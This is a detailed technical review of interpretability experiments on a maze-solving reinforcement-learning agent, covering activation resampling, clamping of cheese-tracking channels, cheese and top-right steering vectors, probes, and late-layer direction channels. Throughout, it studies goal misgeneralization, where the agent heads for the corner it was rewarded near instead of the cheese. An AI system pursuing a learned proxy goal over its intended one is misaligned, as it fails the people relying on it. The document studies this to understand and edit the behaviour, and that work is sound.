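| Channels replaced | Donor with cheese in the same place | Donor with cheese anywhere |
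|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As the hypothesis predicts, the position of the donor's cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels but makes no clear difference for the random ones. The random channels also help to rule out maze size as an explanation. Cheese can be near the edge of the picture only in a large maze, so donors with cheese in the same place as the original maze are probably closer to it in size than other donors are. If the similarity in size were responsible, we would expect the random channels to show an effect too.

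If the cheese-tracking channels carried only the cheese's position, a same-place donor should have changed nothing. Instead, it caused a disruption of 0.88%, about 70% of the 1.26% caused by a donor with its cheese anywhere. It also caused more disruption than swapping the random channels. Turner thought the results were somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true.

The team's first explanation was that it had probably selected channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's moves. To support this, it compared channel 55 with channel 52, which it had picked at random. Replacing only channel 55's activations changed the action probabilities by 0.18% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, and by 0.31% when the cheese was elsewhere. For channel 52, both changes were 0.06%.

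The explanation is plausible, though a single comparison channel is weak evidence for it. It could account for the cheese-tracking channels having larger numbers than the random ones, but not for the 0.88% itself. If a channel carries only the position of the cheese, replacing it with a version that has the cheese in the same place should change nothing, however influential the channel is. Channel 55 has the same problem on its own, since a donor with the cheese in the same place still causes 58% of the disruption.

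The second explanation, that the average is a poor measure, is more convincing. In a maze with 100 free squares, the average change is 1% whether resampling completely reverses the mouse's choice on one square only or shifts the probabilities by one percentage point on every square. The reversal could send the mouse to the other end of the maze, while the small shifts would hardly affect its route. Many small changes from irrelevant wall information could therefore raise the average as much as a few decisive changes caused by the cheese.

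The results at the decision squares fit this explanation. Donors with the cheese in the same place changed the preferred move there 11% of the time, compared with 40% for donors with the cheese elsewhere. One reader suggested an intermediate measure that would weight each square by how much time the mouse would spend there if it followed its action probabilities. This would have needed little extra computation, because the team already had the probabilities for every square.

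A better measure would probably shrink the discrepancy without removing it, because the 11% doesn't depend on averaging over squares. The channels do seem to carry other information, and nearby walls are the obvious candidate because each activation can depend on a wide area. This also weakens the team's suspicion that the negative numbers in channel 55, away from the cheese, were mostly noise. The team suspected this partly because changing the walls would otherwise have disrupted behaviour more. But changing the walls did disrupt behaviour, and the experiment can't show whether the positive or the negative numbers were responsible.

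### How strict the test is

Explanations often score imperfectly under causal scrubbing. Redwood Research tested its own three-part explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets balance, and the network kept 72% of its performance with all three parts under test. A simple first explanation of how another small network copies repeated text preserved 35%, and a more complicated version preserved 86%. By this standard, a partly right but incomplete hypothesis about the maze network is an ordinary result. These percentages measure performance, so they aren't comparable with the 70% of disruption in the maze test. A few months after publication, one of the method's creators admitted being confused about how to interpret the numbers it produces.

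Passing the test wouldn't prove an explanation correct either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal ways to test such hypotheses. It can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. For instance, cheese in these mazes always lies on an open square, so a donor maze with cheese in the same place also has an open square there. Resampling alone can't show that a channel responds to the cheese rather than to some combination of the cheese and the opening around it.

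### Eleven copies or eleven different parts

Mini and colleagues take the number of cheese-tracking channels as a sign that the network represents its goal redundantly. That would explain why removing channel 55 had so little effect, since ten other channels still marked the cheese. Kousar and Zia found a strong redundancy effect in their image networks, where removing all the blocks of one type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times the total damage from removing each block separately.

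The eleven channels look alike when visualized, but they may do different jobs. The team also used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output, and found signs that later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently. Grietzer suggested that each channel might trigger a slightly different cheese-seeking computation under slightly different conditions. The channels would then be more like inputs to several subshards than redundant copies, which is closer to what shard theory describes.

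Ablating the channels one by one, in pairs and all together could help to separate these possibilities. Ablating redundant channels should have a small effect one at a time and a large effect together, while ablating channels with different functions should affect the mouse in different mazes. The team described only one single-channel ablation, of channel 55, and gave no numbers for its effect. The list of eleven channels is also probably incomplete, because real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than editing all eleven does.

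## Redirecting the agent by changing single activations

Resampling had redirected the mouse by giving the eleven channels values from another maze. Turner suspected that the team could redirect it without a second maze by writing a false cheese position into channel 55. He was so eager to try this that he didn't record a prediction first. The edit often worked, though much better in some parts of the maze than in others.

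### Writing a position into channel 55

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a target square on the 25×25 grid, counting the extra wall around a small maze. Take column 20, row 10.
2. Multiply both numbers by 16/25 to find the matching place on the channel's 16×16 grid. Here that gives 12.8 and 6.4, which picks out one cell.
3. Run the network on the real picture as far as the layer that contains the eleven channels. In channel 55, replace the number in the chosen cell with +5.5.
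4. Let the later layers finish the computation, and draw the mouse's move from the resulting probabilities.
5. Do the same on every turn. The network has no memory, so a single edit would affect only one move.

Channel 55 normally reaches about 0.6 at the cheese, so +5.5 is far above its usual peak. Mini and colleagues chose this value by trying a range of values on one maze. In three of the four mazes they use to illustrate the edit, the mouse goes to the target and ignores the real cheese, but in the fourth the edit fails. Each edit changes only one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

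These successes count against the possibility that the network uses the cheese's position mainly to locate the top right. If it did, as Mini and colleagues pointed out, a false peak in channel 55 would have conflicted with the true peaks in the other ten channels, and the mouse might have lost its way. But the mouse still found its way through the maze, often to the false peak.

Clamping also shows the direction of an influence, because the experimenter can see where the mouse goes afterwards. Some other methods don't show this. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examined a maze network from the same family using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to an output. In one maze, the map was bright around the cheese, but the mouse moved away from it, towards the top right. The map showed that the cheese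 mattered to the move, but not whether it attracted the mouse.

The team also tried replacing all of channel 55 with -0.2, roughly its normal background value, except for a high positive number at the target. The mouse responded to the target about as well as before and was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the true peak. Redirecting the mouse apparently doesn't require anything else channel 55 normally carries, such as information about nearby walls. The team judged this from the arrow diagrams and published no numbers.

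### Editing several channels at once

In a second version, the team clamped the matching cell in all eleven channels to +1.0. In a third, they clamped it to +2.3 in only the seven channels they called effective. Clamping all eleven channels worked best and clamping channel 55 alone worked worst, even though the value used for channel 55 alone was more than five times the value used for each of the eleven.

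This order suggests that the other four channels (7, 42, 44 and 99) do contribute after all. But Mini and colleagues mention adjusting the strength only for the one-channel and eleven-channel edits, so the seven-channel edit may have done worse than the eleven-channel one only because +2.3 was a poor strength for it.

### Scoring the edits

To measure the effect, the team took 100 mazes, removed the cheese to reduce noise, and aimed each edit at every open square in turn. For each target they computed the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to it:

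$$\text{score}=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps from the starting square, in the bottom left, to the target, and $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct move at the $k$th step. If the target is the starting square itself, the score is the probability of doing nothing. The team coloured each square by its score to map where they could send the mouse.

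| Condition | Activations clamped | Value | Average score on 13×13 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | none | shown only as a map |
| Channel 55 | 1 | +5.5 | 0.647 |
| All eleven channels | 11 | +1.0 | 0.695 |
| Real cheese on the target | 0 | none | shown only as a map |

Not all of the 0.647 average is due to the edit, and without an average for the unedited network, we can't tell how much is. The average includes squares on the way to the top-right corner, where the mouse tends to go anyway, and the map for the unedited network also shows high scores there.

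The averages probably also come from very few mazes. The examples in the paper include eight 13×13 mazes from the first hundred, about the number expected if the generator picks evenly among its twelve sizes. One of the eight is the maze the team used to tune the +5.5 clamp. The paper gives no measure of spread for the two averages, though the eleven-channel edit also did better at other maze sizes.

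### What a score of 0.647 means

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the mouse often reaches the target. If the target is 20 steps away and each step towards it has a probability of 0.647, the score is 0.647, but the chance of taking all 20 steps in a row is $0.647^{20}$, or about 0.02%. Editing the extra channels would raise the probability per step to 0.695 and the chance of walking directly to the target to about 0.07%, which is about four times as high but still very small.

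These percentages underestimate how often the mouse arrives, because it can waste a move, or step back and forward again, and still get there. In a plain corridor, a mouse that moves forward with probability 0.647 at each time step will almost certainly reach the end if it has enough time. Junctions matter much more, and a geometric mean can hide their effect. For example, if a path has 19 steps with a probability of 0.95 and one junction where the mouse takes the right branch only 1% of the time, its score is 0.76. This is higher than either of the team's averages, although the mouse will usually end up somewhere else.

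The score also does not measure whether the mouse stops at the target, so a mouse that passes through the target on its way to the corner can score as well as one that stays at the target.

A count of how often the mouse reached each target within a fixed number of turns would have been easier to interpret. The closest thing is a team member's guess, made in reply to a question about the largest mazes from a reader of the forum post, that editing about eleven activations would succeed 50% of the time for the top-left corner and about 14% for the bottom-right. The team hadn't calculated the actual rates.

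### Where the edits fail

The edits work best for targets near the route from the start to the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, the average score is about 0.9 for squares on that route. It falls below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off the route and levels off at about 0.2 farther out. An agent that picked among its five actions at random would also score 0.2, so the mouse has practically no chance of walking straight to these distant squares.

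Mini and colleagues also divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The average ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit makes distant squares easier to reach. But the unedited scores for these squares were so low that most of them remain out of reach even after a large relative improvement.

The individual mazes show the same problem. The team applied the clamps from its illustrations to other mazes of the same size, and the paper shows fifteen of these mazes. In some, the mouse's most likely path did not change. When an edit failed, the mouse tended to go to the top right as usual.

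Scores are also lower in larger mazes. The team initially had the opposite impression, based on three examples that included only one large maze. Large mazes have more squares far from the route to the corner, so distance from that route may explain much of the effect of size.

Some of these failures are expected even if the edits imitate cheese well, because the mouse often ignores real cheese far from the corner too. But this can't explain all of them, because placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network probably has cheese-seeking mechanisms besides the eleven channels.

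Trim and Grayston provide some indirect support for this. In an earlier layer of their network's second large block, they found channels that marked the area around the mouse but none that lit up only at the cheese. If their network tracks the cheese later on, as the one studied by Mini and colleagues does, then information about the cheese must pass through that earlier layer in a less visible form. Mini and colleagues found the eleven channels by eye, a method that would miss anything encoded this way.

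The edits are crude, though, which could explain part of the gap. Because the channels are coarser than the maze grid, edits aimed at neighbouring squares are often identical. Real cheese also produces a patch of activations whose height and shape vary from channel to channel, whereas the edits set one cell in every channel to the same value.

A better comparison would use the channels' natural values. The experimenter would place real cheese on the target, record the values of all eleven channels, and copy them into a run on the same maze without cheese. If the mouse were still less attracted to the target than it is to real cheese, something outside the eleven channels would have to explain the difference. The team had already made this kind of swap between different mazes, but the paper doesn't report using it here.

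### Whether channels 42 and 55 are separate subshards

Clamping channel 88 has much the same effect as clamping channel 55, but channel 42 affects the mouse only when the clamp is in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues admitted that they didn't know how to use channel 42 reliably, or when it would have a strong effect.

They nevertheless cited the difference between channels 42 and 55 as evidence for subshards. Replying to a reader who couldn't see how the project related to shard theory, the team explained that each goal should consist of smaller circuits that an experimenter can influence separately. They added that they had looked for shards and thought they had found them.

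The pattern does fit the theory, because all the cheese that earned a reward was near the top right, and training could plausibly have produced a circuit that promotes cheese-seeking only in that area. The difference between the channels is probably also real. Convolutional filters alone would not make channel 42 matter in one region but not another, so the later layers must be combining each channel differently with the rest of the maze or with position.

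But a single circuit could produce the same pattern. Suppose the later layers add up the evidence for cheese at a location, with a weight of 1 for channel 55 and 0.3 for channel 42, and attract the mouse there only if the total passes a threshold. The threshold is 1 near the top-right corner and 4 elsewhere. A clamp of +5.5 in channel 55 contributes 5.5, which passes both thresholds. The same clamp in channel 42 contributes 1.65, which is enough only near the corner. Channel 42 would seem to have its own local cheese-seeking circuit, although it is a weaker input to the shared one.

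Clamping channel 42 at several strengths could help distinguish these explanations. In the example, a clamp of +15 would contribute 4.5 and attract the mouse everywhere. If channel 42's effect were instead limited to the same parts of the maze at every strength, a separate circuit would be more likely. The published maps cover channel 55 and all eleven channels together, but not channel 42 or 88 alone, so even the boundaries of channel 42's effect are uncertain.

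Channel 88 makes it hard to count subshards by counting channels. If it does the same job as channel 55, the two are more likely to be inputs to one circuit than separate parts of the cheese goal. A later study that builds on the maze work, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found no specialized channels in its agent, but adding the same number to every cell of one channel could still redirect the agent. An experimenter can therefore change an agent's target through a single channel even when that channel isn't specialized.

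## Adding and subtracting activation patterns

Mini and colleagues also edited the network with patterns from its own activations, instead of the hand-chosen values used in the clamping edits. They ran the network on two pictures that differed in one respect and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then added or subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, while the network chose its moves. This was the only kind of edit they aimed at both of the agent's apparent goals, with one vector for the cheese and another for the top-right corner.

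### The cheese vector

The cheese vector is the difference between a maze's activations with and without cheese, which had led Grietzer to channel 55. The mouse is on its starting square in the bottom left both times. Let $A(\text{cheese},x)$ be all 32,768 activations in the layer with the eleven channels when the maze contains cheese and the mouse is on square $x$. If $x_0$ is the starting square, the cheese vector is

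$$v=A(\text{cheese},x_0)-A(\text{no cheese},x_0)$$

As the mouse moves through the maze, the experimenter replaces the layer's activations at each square with

$$A'(x)=A(\text{cheese},x)+\alpha v$$

and lets the later layers finish the computation. Setting $\alpha$ to -1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. The vector stays the same wherever the mouse goes.

The team illustrates this with an imaginary layer that has only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 1). If the mouse later reaches a square where the activations would be (0, 0), subtracting the vector changes them to (-1, -1).

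At the starting square, subtraction necessarily cancels the cheese's effect on the layer. In the example, (1, 3) minus (1, 1) is (0, 2), which is what the layer computes when there is no cheese. The later layers receive input only through this one, so the move probabilities must also match those for the maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the network's input is different and the match is no longer guaranteed, which is why the team considered the edit more than an arithmetic trick.

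In some large mazes, though, subtracting the vector has exactly the same effect on this layer as hiding the cheese. Each activation in the layer depends on only part of the picture, so the cheese and the mouse can be too far apart to affect the same activations. If the cheese is that far from both the mouse's starting square and its current square, it changes the layer in the same way with the mouse on either square, and subtracting the vector removes exactly that change. In small mazes, or once the mouse is near the cheese, subtraction can only approximate hiding the cheese.

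### Results in 100 mazes

Mini and colleagues tested the vector at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting it lowered the median probability of the step towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the top right rose substantially, and other moves were mostly unaffected. The probability of the step towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

Adding the vector had practically no effect, and other values of $\alpha$ made no appreciable difference. The team first thought the vector might contain a general motivation to seek cheese, but then adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, at least in mazes where it usually doesn't.

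To check that subtraction wasn't just disrupting the network, the team added random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries. This made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, whereas subtracting the cheese vector had left it able to navigate. But this control is too harsh, because the random numbers disturb the whole layer, while the cheese affects less than half of it. A better control is to apply the cheese vector from one maze in another maze whose cheese is in a different place. When the team tried this, the vector had no effect.

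Steering has failed this kind of check in another agent. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a test of vectors associated with the colours red and yellow in a robot's policy. The vectors did not consistently move the robot towards chips of the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those from random vectors. That test used a different method for finding the vectors, but it shows that an agent can be much harder to steer than the maze network.

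### Where the cheese vector transfers

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the picture. If so, a vector from one maze should work in any maze with cheese in the same place, whatever the walls look like. The team found this in two mazes with different layouts. Vectors often worked when the cheese was up to two squares from its original position in each direction, but not much farther. This roughly fits a layer in which each activation covers about one and a half squares.

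The team also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the maze. The arrow diagrams were practically identical in two of the mazes they show, but differed in a few others, including a U-shaped maze that seems to be one of the smallest. Subtraction is least likely to match removing the cheese in small mazes, because the mouse is never far from the cheese.

One reader pointed out that subtracting the cheese from the pixels would erase it from the picture, and that subtraction might stop working at the layer where the network begins to plan its moves. Turner, replying to a similar question under his follow-up post, *Maze-Solving Agents* (2023), recalled that the chosen layer was the only one that gave interesting results. That is puzzling, because activations in earlier layers depend on even smaller parts of the picture, so subtraction there should come closer to erasing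 the cheese, as long as the edit covers everything passed on to later layers. A layer-by-layer comparison would be more informative than Turner's recollection.

For the same post, Turner tried the technique on the other fourteen maze networks, having given an 80% probability that it would visibly work on at least seven. It worked on all the networks that ever go out of their way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the one trained with a 2×2 cheese region. The effect is therefore not peculiar to one network, but it isn't strong evidence for shards, because hiding the cheese should stop any network from seeking it. In the 6×6 network, *adding* the vector also increased cheese-seeking in one maze, so the effect isn't always one-sided.

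### The top-right vector

A colleague had told Turner that if the technique was any good, more than one vector should work in the maze. Turner had already tried and failed to find others. This time he used Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more likely to go to the top right when the highest square it can reach there is closer to the corner.

He therefore took a maze in which walls blocked the way to the corner and made a copy with an open corridor leading there. Both pictures had the mouse on the starting square and the cheese in its usual place. The top-right vector is the layer's activations on the maze with the corridor minus its activations on the original. (The main text of the paper reverses this subtraction and leaves out the cheese in one picture, but its appendix agrees with Turner's post.)

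Turner gave this idea a 30% chance of working, and it worked on the first try. With the vector added, the mouse reached the corner even in the standard maze where it normally stops short. Mini and colleagues report that, in the test on 100 mazes, adding the vector increased the probability of the mouse going to the top right, but subtracting it did not reduce that probability.

Making the edit stronger increased its effect only up to a point. In a maze that Turner shows at several strengths, half the vector had a minor effect and the whole vector had a strong one, but five or ten times the vector added little. At twenty times, the mouse became much more likely to go down or left. The edit usually had less effect in small mazes, and in one it had none.

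The vector often transferred between mazes, but in one of the failures, the mouse went to the middle of a large maze when Turner added the vector from a very small one. Small mazes sit in the centre of the picture with extra wall around them, so the small maze's corner was near the middle of the large maze. The vector therefore seems to mark a place in the picture, much as the cheese vector does. A general desire for the corner should have sent the mouse to the large maze's corner.

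### Why each vector works in one direction

Turner wrote that he wished he knew why subtracting the top-right vector had so little effect. The arithmetic at the starting square may explain the results for both vectors.

| Edit | Activations at the starting square | Effect at the decision square |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | same as without cheese | step towards cheese much less likely |
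| Add the cheese vector | twice those with cheese, minus those without | practically none |
| Add the top-right vector | same as with the corridor open | step towards top right more likely |
| Subtract the top-right vector | twice those of the original maze, minus those with the corridor | no drop in steps towards top right |

The two effective edits give the later layers the activations of a real picture in which the mouse would behave differently without any edit. The two ineffective edits exaggerate something already in the picture. In the two-number example, adding the cheese vector gives (2, 4), which matches neither picture. In channel 55, it would raise the peak at the cheese from about 0.6 to about 1.4. If the network has already detected the cheese, a higher peak in the same place may not matter. Clamping a high value on an empty square instead creates a new peak.

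A reader similarly suggested that adding the top-right vector introduces a path that wasn't there, and that subtracting it has no effect when there is no path to remove. Another reader argued that if the vector directly encoded how strongly the top right attracts the mouse, subtracting it should have an effect whether or not a path exists. This is a good reason to think the vector encodes something closer to the presence of a path.

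Turner's examples subtract the vector in mazes without the corridor, so the failed subtraction doesn't show that the corner's pull is hard to weaken. In a maze with the corridor, subtracting the vector would at first give the network exactly the activations of the maze without it, and Grietzer had already seen that the corner attracts the mouse less in mazes without the corridor. A more useful test would check whether the effect lasts as the mouse moves.

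Later research also suggests that adding a pattern doesn't always strengthen the behaviour it goes with. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in the attention heads of other models that reliably indicate a concept but suppress it when added. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference and how well steering worked.

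### Using both vectors at once

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. In the maze they show, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The researchers were surprised that the vectors did not interfere with each other. But they give no numbers for the combination, and in an appendix heading they claim only that the vectors "sometimes" don't interfere.

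Turner called the effects "roughly additive". A reader of his post made this precise. Let $D(s,t)$ be the change in the network's output after adding $s$ times the cheese vector and $t$ times the top-right vector. The effects are additive if

$$D(s,t)=D(s,0)+D(0,t)$$

Testing a single maze with $s=-1$ and $t=+1$ doesn't show for which values of $s$ and $t$ this holds. It is also an easy case, because both edits make the mouse more likely to choose the corner over the cheese, so their effects on that choice don't conflict. Strengthening the mouse's attraction to both the cheese and the corner would be a harder test, but adding the cheese vector doesn't strengthen anything in this network.

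The layer's layout probably helps too. If the cheese is far from the new corridor, the two vectors change mostly different parts of the grid, and adding them leaves each pattern almost intact. At the starting square, the result is close to what the network would compute for a maze with an open corridor and no cheese. Language models don't have this advantage, because vectors for different traits usually change the same activations. *ORBIT* (2026) explains that adding separately obtained vectors is unstable in practice, partly because the larger ones can dominate.

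### What the vectors say about separable goals

If the goals were separable, an experimenter could weaken either pull without changing the other. Subtracting the cheese vector doesn't clearly show even half of this. The mouse still finds its way to the top right, but it would do much the same if the cheese were deleted from the picture, and an agent with one objective covering both targets would also go to the corner if it detected no cheese. Whether hiding the cheese changes a goal or only a belief is a further question.

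The team has no edit that does the reverse, weakening the pull of the corner while leaving cheese-seeking intact. In one of Turner's examples, adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese on its way to the corner. The two pulls might still be separate, with the stronger one determining the mouse's path, but a single calculation that compares both targets would give the same result.

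The lack of interference is therefore better evidence that the network detects the cheese and the route to the corner separately than that it has separate goals. An experimenter seems able to change how the network represents one without changing how it represents the other, at least in some mazes.

A vector based on the agent's choices might come closer to representing a goal. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) adapts existing steering methods to a small grid world with two routes to the same goal by contrasting activations from successful runs along each route. The equivalent in the maze would be to contrast activations at decision squares where the mouse chose the cheese with activations at those where it chose the corner, using mazes matched for distance so that the vector didn't just reflect the layout.

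Averaging cheese vectors over many positions could also help, because it would blur the location and keep what the vectors have in common. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an overview of steering methods, reports that later work on language models produced more robust vectors by averaging over many pairs of inputs instead of using a single pair. If adding or subtracting the average cheese vector changed cheese-seeking throughout the maze, it would be much better evidence for a general cheese motivation than any single-maze vector.

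The evidence about components is also uneven, because the team traced only the cheese-seeking goal to particular channels. A top-right vector doesn't imply that there are channels specific to the corner. Opening a corridor changes the walls in the picture, so any channel that responds to walls or open squares could contribute to the vector, including channels that the mouse uses to navigate everywhere else. One reader suggested looking for activations that correlate with how close the highest reachable square is to the corner, which could have been a first step towards finding any corner-specific channels.

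## How the pulls towards cheese and corner become a move

The edits described so far all act on one layer about halfway through the network, where eleven channels follow the cheese. But knowing where the cheese is does not tell the mouse which way to go. Seven more convolutional layers process the activations after that point, and another pooling step shrinks each channel to an 8×8 grid. The network then flattens its grids into one long list. A fully connected layer, in which every output draws on every number in the list, combines them, and a final layer produces the action scores. (There are fifteen scores for only five actions. Trim and Grayston count seven that do nothing, and the other eight share the four directions.)

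If the agent has one component for the cheese and another for the corner, their influences must combine somewhere along this route. Researchers have examined several points on it, but not every step between them.

### Early signs of route-finding

Trim and Grayston began with the first convolutional layer of their maze network. Its individual channels responded to walls, paths and corners, but none singled out the mouse or the cheese. They then treated the values of all 64 channels at each position as the coordinates of a point, and used a clustering program to group points that lay close together. With some manual correction, both the mouse and the cheese stood out from their surroundings.

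Each outer edge of the maze also formed its own group. Trim and Grayston thought this might be an artifact of how convolutions treat image borders. Even an artifact could be useful to the network, because later layers need some way to distinguish the top right from the bottom left.

In the next convolutional layer, the mouse's influence seemed to spread along the passages, with "mouse goes right" following one path and "mouse goes up" another. To Trim and Grayston, this looked like the start of a flood fill, a method that explores a maze by spreading from one square through the open passages. If they are right, the network starts to label passages by the first move that leads into them well before the cheese-tracking channels. Later layers could then use the label at the cheese, or at the corner, to find the right move. This interpretation is a guess, and they call the pattern itself fuzzy.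 In the layer with channel 55, the clustering mostly stopped working, and one of the programs put many positions in a single group and each remaining position in its own group.

### Where distance starts to matter

The 2024 study that tested the original network in an empty room also trained probes, which are simple statistical models that predict a fact from a layer's activations. Its data covered every position of the mouse and the cheese in a 15×15 room, and half the pictures contained cheese. Probes on every layer tested, from the input picture to the action scores, could predict whether a picture contained cheese. Their accuracy was perfect at most layers and 90% at the action scores.

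A probe needed more than 100 activations after the network's first residual block, but only one in the layer with the eleven cheese-tracking channels. The room's small size makes this result less impressive. Cheese can affect activations in that layer from up to about eight squares away, so one activation near the centre can just about cover the whole room. No single activation in that layer could cover a full-size maze.

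It would be odd if the probes had failed, since the cheese is plainly visible in the picture. The study's next measurement is more useful. For each layer, it calculated how much adding cheese changed the activations:

$$m=\frac{\lVert A(\text{cheese})-A(\text{no cheese})\rVert}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $A$ is the list of the layer's $N$ activations, and the bars denote the length of the difference between the two lists. The cheese stayed in the bottom-left corner while the mouse moved away from it along the diagonal.

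In the earlier layers, $m$ was nearly the same wherever the mouse was. From the first residual block of the third large block onwards, it depended on distance, most of all in the fully connected layer. It had fallen sharply by the time the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. Another set of probes, trained to predict the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese, gave similar results. In the layer with the eleven channels, a probe using 10,000 activations explained 98% of the variation in distance. In the first residual block of the third large block, even a single activation was noticeably informative.

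So distance mostly starts to matter after the cheese-tracking channels. This agrees with the argument that many activations in the middle layer can't depend on both the mouse and distant cheese. The pattern is weaker evidence for the study's suggestion that the fully connected layer encodes the value of nearby cheese. The study points out that this layer feeds the critic, but it also feeds the action scores. Cheese affects the mouse's next move mostly when the two are close, so a layer that only encoded the next move would show the same pattern. The study also didn't edit the layer to find out what it does.

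### Channels for "up" and "right"

The last convolutional layer is easier to interpret. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a July 2023 project from the ARENA training programme, compared two mazes that differed by a single wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in one maze and right in the other. An activation that was the same in both mazes could not encode the difference between the two moves. Rotating the mazes gave eight images, two for each direction.

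Channel 121 stood out. Its activations added up to 36.7 and 35.3 in the two pictures where the cheese was up, and to between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. Channel 21 added up to at least 22.8 when the way to the cheese was down or left, and to no more than 0.8 otherwise. The ten channels with the largest effects could all be read as directions, though some, like channel 21, covered two. The study checked this reading on random mazes only for channel 121 and for channel 73, which means "go right". (These numbers count channels in the last layer, so its channel 7 is not the channel 7 that tracks cheese in the middle of the network.)

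Channel 55 is high at the cheese, wherever the mouse is, while high values in channel 121 appeared only around the mouse. So between the layers containing these channels, the network has turned a place in the maze into a direction from the mouse's current square.

The direction channels may be so clear partly because of how the mazes are built. The generator puts open squares and walls in a fixed checkered pattern and varies only the squares between them, so the mouse can turn only on every second square. On the squares in between, it can move only vertically or only horizontally. The study's author wondered whether a network trained on less regular mazes would have such a clear "go up" channel.

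### When the channels point to the corner

The study then put the mouse on the decision square of 25×25 mazes and kept only those where channel 121's activations summed to more than 30. It compared 1,000 mazes that had cheese in the top-right training region with 1,000 that had it elsewhere, and ran the same comparison for channel 73. The table shows where each channel's direction led and whether the mouse's most likely move followed it.

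| Channel and cheese position | Leads to cheese, followed | Leads to corner, followed | Leads to cheese, not followed | Leads to corner, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 (up), training region | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 121 (up), elsewhere | 34.7% | 60.4% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| 73 (right), training region | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 73 (right), elsewhere | 33% | 65% | 0% | 2% |

The channels almost always point to the cheese when it is in the training region. When it is elsewhere, they point to the corner about two-thirds of the time, and the mouse still follows them at least 95% of the time. According to the author, the final layers learned to treat a high total in channel 121 as a sign that the cheese is up, which was reliable during training. In the new mazes, the channel is often high because the corner is up, but the final layers respond in the same way. On this account, the misgeneralization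 has already happened by the last convolutional layer.

This is probably broadly right, although the table exaggerates the contrast. The author notes that decision squares in the first group of mazes are on average closer to both the cheese and the corner, and that the comparison doesn't control for this. Because the corner is in the top right, going up or right will often lead to it when the cheese could be anywhere. A channel that was high whenever up was one of the two options could therefore produce some of the 61% without favouring the corner.

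The final layers can't be relying on one channel alone, either. When the cheese was in the training region, channel 73 pointed to the corner in 2% of mazes, and the mouse went to the cheese in every one of those mazes. Channel 121 pointed to the corner in five mazes, and the mouse went there in only two. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse followed these channels to the corner nearly every time. Other activations must have outweighed them when the cheese was in the training region, but not when it was elsewhere.

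The study also found that channel 121 is less likely to show the way to the cheese when the cheese is farther from the corner. In Mini and colleagues' regressions, the distance between cheese and corner was the strongest predictor of the agent's choices. The network therefore makes at least part of the choice between the two before it flattens its grids.

A simple habit of going up, which training would often have rewarded, is a poor explanation for the corner-seeking. In one maze without cheese, Trim and Grayston's network chose up with a probability above 80%, which such a habit could explain. But in another maze, where the mouse could go up but a step left shortened its path to the top right, it went left with a probability of 96%. They also considered whether the mouse might go to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should have left for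 the cheese when it was in the bottom left, but the probability of moving left was below 10%. Each of these tests used a single maze, so the results count against the two explanations without ruling them out.

### Removing channel 121

To test whether channel 121 affects behaviour, the ARENA study set it to zero for whole runs in 1,000 mazes. The mouse started in the bottom-left corner and the cheese was in the bottom right, so going up would seldom help. The study predicted that the mouse would find the cheese more often without the channel. The mazes were 15×15 because in 25×25 mazes the mouse hardly ever reached cheese in that corner.

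The mouse found the cheese in about 40% of mazes with the original network and 52% with the channel removed. Both versions succeeded in 36.6% of mazes, only the edited one in 15.7%, only the original in 3.5%, and neither in 42.2%. These figures add up to only 98%. With 1,000 mazes, each maze is exactly 0.1% of the total, so rounding can't explain the gap, and 20 mazes are unaccounted for. The improvement would hold even if the original network alone had succeeded in all 20, because the edited network would still be ahead by 52.3% to 42.1%.

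The result is also hard to dismiss as general damage, which would probably make the mouse worse at finding cheese. But damage could help if the unedited mouse tends to settle in the top right, because a mouse that wanders more would sometimes come across the cheese. Removing a different channel of similar strength would have tested this, and so would reporting how often the mouse went up before and after the edit. The study's conclusion that high values in channel 121 cause the mouse to go up is still the most natural reading, because the prediction came from what the channel seemed to represent.

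The author next zeroed the sixteen channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes. In the maze shown, this changed the arrows a lot, but the mouse still went to the cheese rather than the top right. The author took this as a sign that the information is spread over many channels, but admitted that the test was not very good. Zero is close to the resting value of channels 121 and 21, but channel 7 in this layer ranges from about 20 to 55, so resampling would have been a fairer test.

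### One component per goal, or shared directions?

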